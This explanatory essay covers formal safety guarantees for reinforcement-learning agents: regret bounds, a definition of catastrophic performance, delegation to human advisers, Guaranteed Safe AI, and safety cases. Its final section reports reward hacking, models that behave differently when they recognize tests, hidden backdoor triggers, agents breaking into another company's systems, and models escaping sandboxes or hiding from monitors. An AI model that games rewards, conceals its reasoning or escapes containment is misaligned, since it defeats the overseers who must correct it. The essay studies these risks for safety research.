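We can build a theorem of this kind from bounds in earlier sections. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, so the highest possible return is 10. Suppose also that the training reward is within 0.01 of the intended reward everywhere, the training environment puts at most 1 percent of the probability on the wrong next states, and the trained policy's return is within 0.1 of the training optimum. The reward error then adds at most 0.2 to the intended regret in deployment, the environment error at most 1.65 and incomplete training at most 0.1, so the total is at most 1.95.

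With γ = 0.99, the same errors allow a loss greater than the highest possible return, so the theorem still holds but guarantees nothing.

The proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the premises. It does not show that the reward is within 0.01 of what the grower wants, or that the simulator matches the real pumps and soil to within 1 percent. A designer has to assume these premises or gather evidence for them.

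### Merely suboptimal or destructive

Even a correct bound of 1.95 on intended regret doesn't show whether the agent does any good. Regret compares the agent with the best case, and an agent can fall far short of that while still improving on what was there before. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) that theorems about regret therefore can't distinguish beneficial agents from harmful ones.

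Some papers also compare the agent with the worst case, as proportional regret does. Marklund and colleagues object that the worst case is what a capable and malicious agent would achieve, whereas the usual concern about AI is that an agent causes damage as a by-product of pursuing a goal that leaves out much of what people want. They propose two other reference values.

The baseline value is the expected intended return if nobody deploys the agent. It includes the effects of whatever people would do without the agent. An agent whose expected intended return is below the baseline value does harm, but the harm may be slight, as when a robot knocks over a vase.

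The orthogonal value, which provides a scale for the harm, is the expected intended return of a sequence of states that is statistically independent of the intended reward. Many sequences qualify, so the definition uses the one with the simplest distribution, meaning the distribution with the shortest description as a computer program. The orthogonal value is roughly the value of a world without the benefits of human effort.

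A value V is then η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value)

At η = 1, the agent has undone the baseline's whole advantage over the orthogonal value. The definition makes sense only if the baseline value exceeds the orthogonal value.

Suppose a greenhouse has ten beds, each planted with one of ten crops. For each bed, the grower wants one crop, dislikes another and is indifferent to the other eight. The grower has not written these preferences down, so the designer must treat every crop as equally likely to be the wanted one or the disliked one until the designer finds a clue in the state of the beds. Each week, a bed adds 0.1 to the intended reward if it holds the wanted crop and subtracts 0.1 if it holds the disliked one.

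With γ = 0.9, a permanent arrangement has a return equal to the number of wanted crops minus the number of detested ones. If the agent can replant every bed at once, the best value is 10 and the worst is −10. An arrangement that ignores the grower's wishes is equally likely to put the wanted crop or the detested crop in a bed, so the orthogonal value is 0.

Suppose there are two greenhouses. In one, a new grower has planted one bed with the wanted crop, and in the other, an established grower has planted nine. All the other beds hold crops that the growers don't mind, and nothing would change without an agent.

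| | New greenhouse | Established greenhouse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best value | 10 | 10 |
| Baseline value | 1 | 9 |
| Orthogonal value | 0 | 0 |
| Agent's value | 2 | 2 |
| Regret | 8 | 8 |
| Change from baseline | +1 | −7 |
| Largest η for which the result is η-catastrophic | None | 0.78 |

Regret is 8 and proportional regret is 0.4 in both greenhouses, but one agent has planted an extra bed correctly and the other has destroyed seven ninths of what the grower had built up.

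A regret bound is more informative once we know the baseline. If intended regret is at most 2, the agent's value is at least 8. The new grower is then certain to gain at least 7, while the established grower might lose up to 1, which is 0.11 on the catastrophe scale. To rule out a 0.5-catastrophic result for the established grower, the regret bound would have to be below 5.5.

Marklund and colleagues give an example on a 48 × 48 grid, where reward is high near one square and low near another. People have already moved the state close to the high-reward square and continue to move it closer. With γ = 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable starting state and 3.7 from later improvements. The orthogonal value is 0, so an agent with a value of 3.9 or less would be 0.5-catastrophic.

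They concede that nobody would call a path through a grid a catastrophe, so they also discuss Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. Suppose the designer wants a particular city and a human player has been building it for a long time. The game world has a billion cells and 440 types of block. A Python program that makes every arrangement of blocks equally likely needs only 12 symbols, not counting standard opening and closing code. A program that short almost certainly can't describe a city, so the simplest distribution will not contain the city the designer wants. It also won't contain the city the designer most detests, which is why the orthogonal value is far above the worst case.

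This argument is informal, and it depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description. Marklund and colleagues regard such languages as pathological, but leave open whether there is a deeper reason why simple states are rarely desirable.

The definition also uses averages, so it can miss a rare disaster. Suppose an agent gives the established grower a perfect greenhouse with 99 percent probability and replants every bed at random with 1 percent probability. Its value is 9.9, which is above the baseline of 9, so under the definition its performance isn't catastrophic to any degree. A grower who fears the 1 percent case needs a separate limit on the probability of that case.

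### Regret in the user's preferences, with traps

In her learning-theoretic agenda, AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy keeps regret bounds but measures regret by the user's own preferences. She seeks such bounds even for environments with traps, where a mistake can be permanent. Pacchiano and colleagues bound regret in a person's own score with a preference-based algorithm, but it works in episodes that restart, so no mistake is permanent.

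Kosoy's approach to traps is delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent can hand over any step to a human. In the earlier example with two levers, one lever pays 0.5 per step and the other leads permanently to either 1 or 0 per step. Over a million steps, an agent that learns without delegating has an expected regret of at least 250,000 in one of the two cases.

Now the agent also has an adviser who knows the levers. If the second lever is good, the adviser pulls it with probability 0.1 at each step, and if it is bad, the adviser never pulls it. The agent lets the adviser act for the first 150 steps. If the adviser doesn't pull the second lever in that time, the agent uses the first lever from then on.

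1. If the second lever is bad, the first lever is the best choice throughout, and the agent loses nothing.
2. If the second lever is good, the adviser uses the first lever for nine steps on average before switching, which costs 4.5.
3. The chance that the adviser never pulls a good lever in 150 steps is about one in 7 million. This adds less than 0.1 to the expected regret.

Expected regret is therefore below 5 in both cases. The agent learns from what the adviser does, so it never has to test the lever itself.

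People don't recognize every trap, especially when an agent can take actions that no person has tried. If the adviser pulls a bad lever by mistake with probability 0.001 per step, the chance of at least one such mistake in 150 steps is 14 percent, and the expected regret rises to about 70,000.

Part of the reply is to change what the agent is compared with. According to Marklund and colleagues, Kosoy's *The hippocratic principle* (2021) proposes comparing it with an agent that always delegates to the human. In the example, an adviser working alone for a million steps would almost certainly pull the bad lever at some point and would lose about 499,500 on average. The agent does far better because it stops asking after 150 steps. So a guarantee of doing no worse than the human can hold even where a guarantee of low regret fails. But if the human would do badly alone, a guarantee of doing no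 worse may still permit a disaster.

A proof of this kind covers when the algorithm delegates, what it learns and how much it can lose. It assumes that the environment belongs to the stated class, that the adviser avoids traps and sometimes takes the best action, and that a known rule connects the user's behaviour or feedback with the user's preferences. Only evidence can show whether a particular user fits these assumptions. Kosoy's result, mentioned in an earlier section, is for finite MDPs, so a designer who uses a neural network would also have to show that the network behaves enough like the algorithm in the proof.

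### Guaranteed Safe AI

Instead of asking for a nearly optimal agent, a designer can ask for one that stays within limits. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of methods with this aim. Each method has three components:

- A **world model** is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
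- A **verifier** produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, to show that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The original greenhouse, with one pump, is simple enough to do this by hand. Suppose the grower specifies that whenever the soil dries out, it must be moist again within 12 hours with probability at least 95 percent. To allow for wear, the world model assumes only that each hour of pumping moistens dry soil with probability at least 1/4. Under the policy "pump only when dry", the soil is still dry after 12 hours with probability at most (3/4)¹², or 3.2 percent. The policy therefore meets the specification for every pump the model allows.

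The calculation uses only the finished policy, so it needs no premise about the learning algorithm, which is the hardest premise to meet in deep reinforcement learning. A network that stopped training early, on a reward with known faults, could still pass. Verification becomes the difficult part, since engineers find it hard to verify even fairly simple computer programs. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that progress in automated theorem proving will make it much easier. They also accept weaker results than a full proof, such as an estimated bound on the probability of harm that becomes accurate with more computation.

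A safety specification usually covers less than the intended task. For example, "pump always" also meets the grower's specification, although it wastes water. But a specification can express some requirements that a reward cannot, including certain ones about the order of events. Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a specification can be fully satisfied, so that the system has no reason to keep optimizing. A controller that meets the 95 percent limit gains nothing by exceeding it, whereas the boat in the lagoon could always gain more points by circling again.

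Critics doubt that anyone can produce an adequate world model for a system that deals with people, markets or ecosystems. Dalrymple and colleagues answer this objection in three ways:

- The model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that is provably safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.
- The AI systems that people fear most are those that can carry out complicated plans reliably. If such systems are possible, then sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible too.
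- Every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit.

The formula in the first reply shows how accurate a model has to be. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability of safety is only 37 percent. Raising it to 99 percent requires an ε of about 0.00001.

The reply about capable systems is weaker than it looks, because a verifier has to cover every relevant effect of anything the system might do, while a planner has to predict only the results of the plan it chooses. The planner's predictions may also come from a neural network that nobody can inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate model of human behaviour may be impossible to interpret. They suggest listing things that people might do and verifying the system against all of them, much as a robust MDP uses a set of transition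 models. Such a set can be easy to understand, but it makes safety harder to prove. If the model allows any pedestrian to step into a delivery robot's path at any moment, the verifier may be able to prove safety only for a robot that barely moves.

Every approach relies on beliefs about the world, including regret bounds and testing. This is a reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't make them true.

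The intended task may also be hard to specify. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

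Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers already write specifications for narrower problems, such as avoiding collisions or keeping a drone inside a safe region. Their eight-level scale runs from no specification to one that captures everything people might want in every context. Handwritten rules for limited safety properties are in the middle, so a useful guarantee doesn't require a complete theory of human values. For concepts that are hard to define, they suggest learning part of the specification from data or using several specifications at once. Learning the specification brings back the problem of reward learning, because someone has to show that the data reflect what people want.

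Successful verification proves that the finished system meets the specification in the world model. The proof assumes that the model covers the deployment and that the specification rules out what people would regard as harm. Experts can test and audit the model and the specification, which provides evidence for these assumptions but does not prove them.

### Safety cases, tests and monitoring

Developers of large language models currently have neither a regret bound that covers their training nor a world model detailed enough for a useful proof. They can still test, restrict and monitor their systems, and organize the evidence in a safety case, a practice that comes from safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given context.

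OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026. OpenAI wants developers to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

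The Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* give these details of what a case should cover:

- **Alignment training.** Developers review the training data with AI agents and by hand, and repair environments in which a model could score well by reward hacking. They adjust the graders to penalize exploits, and they track whether models recognize tests and change their behaviour. Automated graders do not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it.
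- **Containment.** Developers strengthen the sandboxes, which are the isolated computer systems where models train, and the infrastructure around them. They attack these systems themselves to find weaknesses, and they store records of the agents' activity in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** A live system should catch as many misaligned actions as possible. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the affected run pauses automatically.

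Under the guidelines, someone from another team also writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI plans to pause all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, may invalidate the case. After a serious incident, researchers look for the cause with controlled experiments, and the company publishes what they find. As The Indian Express notes, the guidelines apply to reinforcement-learning training, not deployment.

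Of the four premises, the work on training data and graders supports the one linking reward to task. Checking whether models recognize tests bears on the premise about the class of environments, because if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, its test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in deployment. Containment and monitoring support neither premise, but are meant to limit the damage if a premise is false.

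OpenAI relies heavily on that second line of defence. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the training systems. It concluded from the July incident that sandboxes alone are not enough, and it monitors models in most internal and external deployments.

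The main argument against relying on tests, from Dalrymple and colleagues, is that testers can find failures but can't show that none remain. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. A developer could also hide a trigger for bad behaviour in a model so well that finding it would be as hard as breaking a cryptographic code. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later reduced failures to under 0.4 percent per decade.

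Even perfect test results support only limited conclusions. A self-driving car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37 percent chance of covering a million miles without failing. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a car that does so probably has a failure rate below one per million miles, but being 95 percent confident of that takes about three million miles without a failure. Even then, the conclusion holds only if the roads, the weather and other drivers' behaviour stay the same. If a system can recognize a test and behaves well only then, more testing of the same kind won't show how it behaves the rest of the time.

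Defenders of safety cases can reply that a case doesn't have to depend on one kind of test. If a sandbox fails once in 1,000 attempts and a monitor misses one escape in 1,000, both fail together once in a million attempts, if the failures are independent. But they may not be independent, because a model that can break out of the sandbox may also be able to hide from the monitor. The combined failure rate could then be close to one in 1,000. Developers can look for such joint failures by attacking both safeguards at once, but this too produces evidence rather than proof.

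OpenAI has also asked outsiders to check some of its claims. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026 to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions. It will assess four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
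- Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

None of these claims requires the training algorithm to be close to optimal, and all can be checked by observation. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. The blog's author welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of an earlier promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

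A safety case built this way proves none of the four premises. It assumes that test conditions resemble deployment closely enough and that the safeguards don't all fail together, and it relies on evidence for the rest. But developers can write one for a system that no existing theorem covers.

A safety case can also include proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues call for safety cases with quantified guarantees, based on theory, experiment or both. The greenhouse proof applies only if the pump moistens dry soil at least a quarter of the time. Suppose the grower tests a badly worn pump for 100 hours on dry soil and it works in 40 of them. The grower can be 95 percent confident that this pump's true rate is above about 0.32, so the proof applies to it. The safety case still depends on the grower replacing each pump before it becomes more worn than the one tested.
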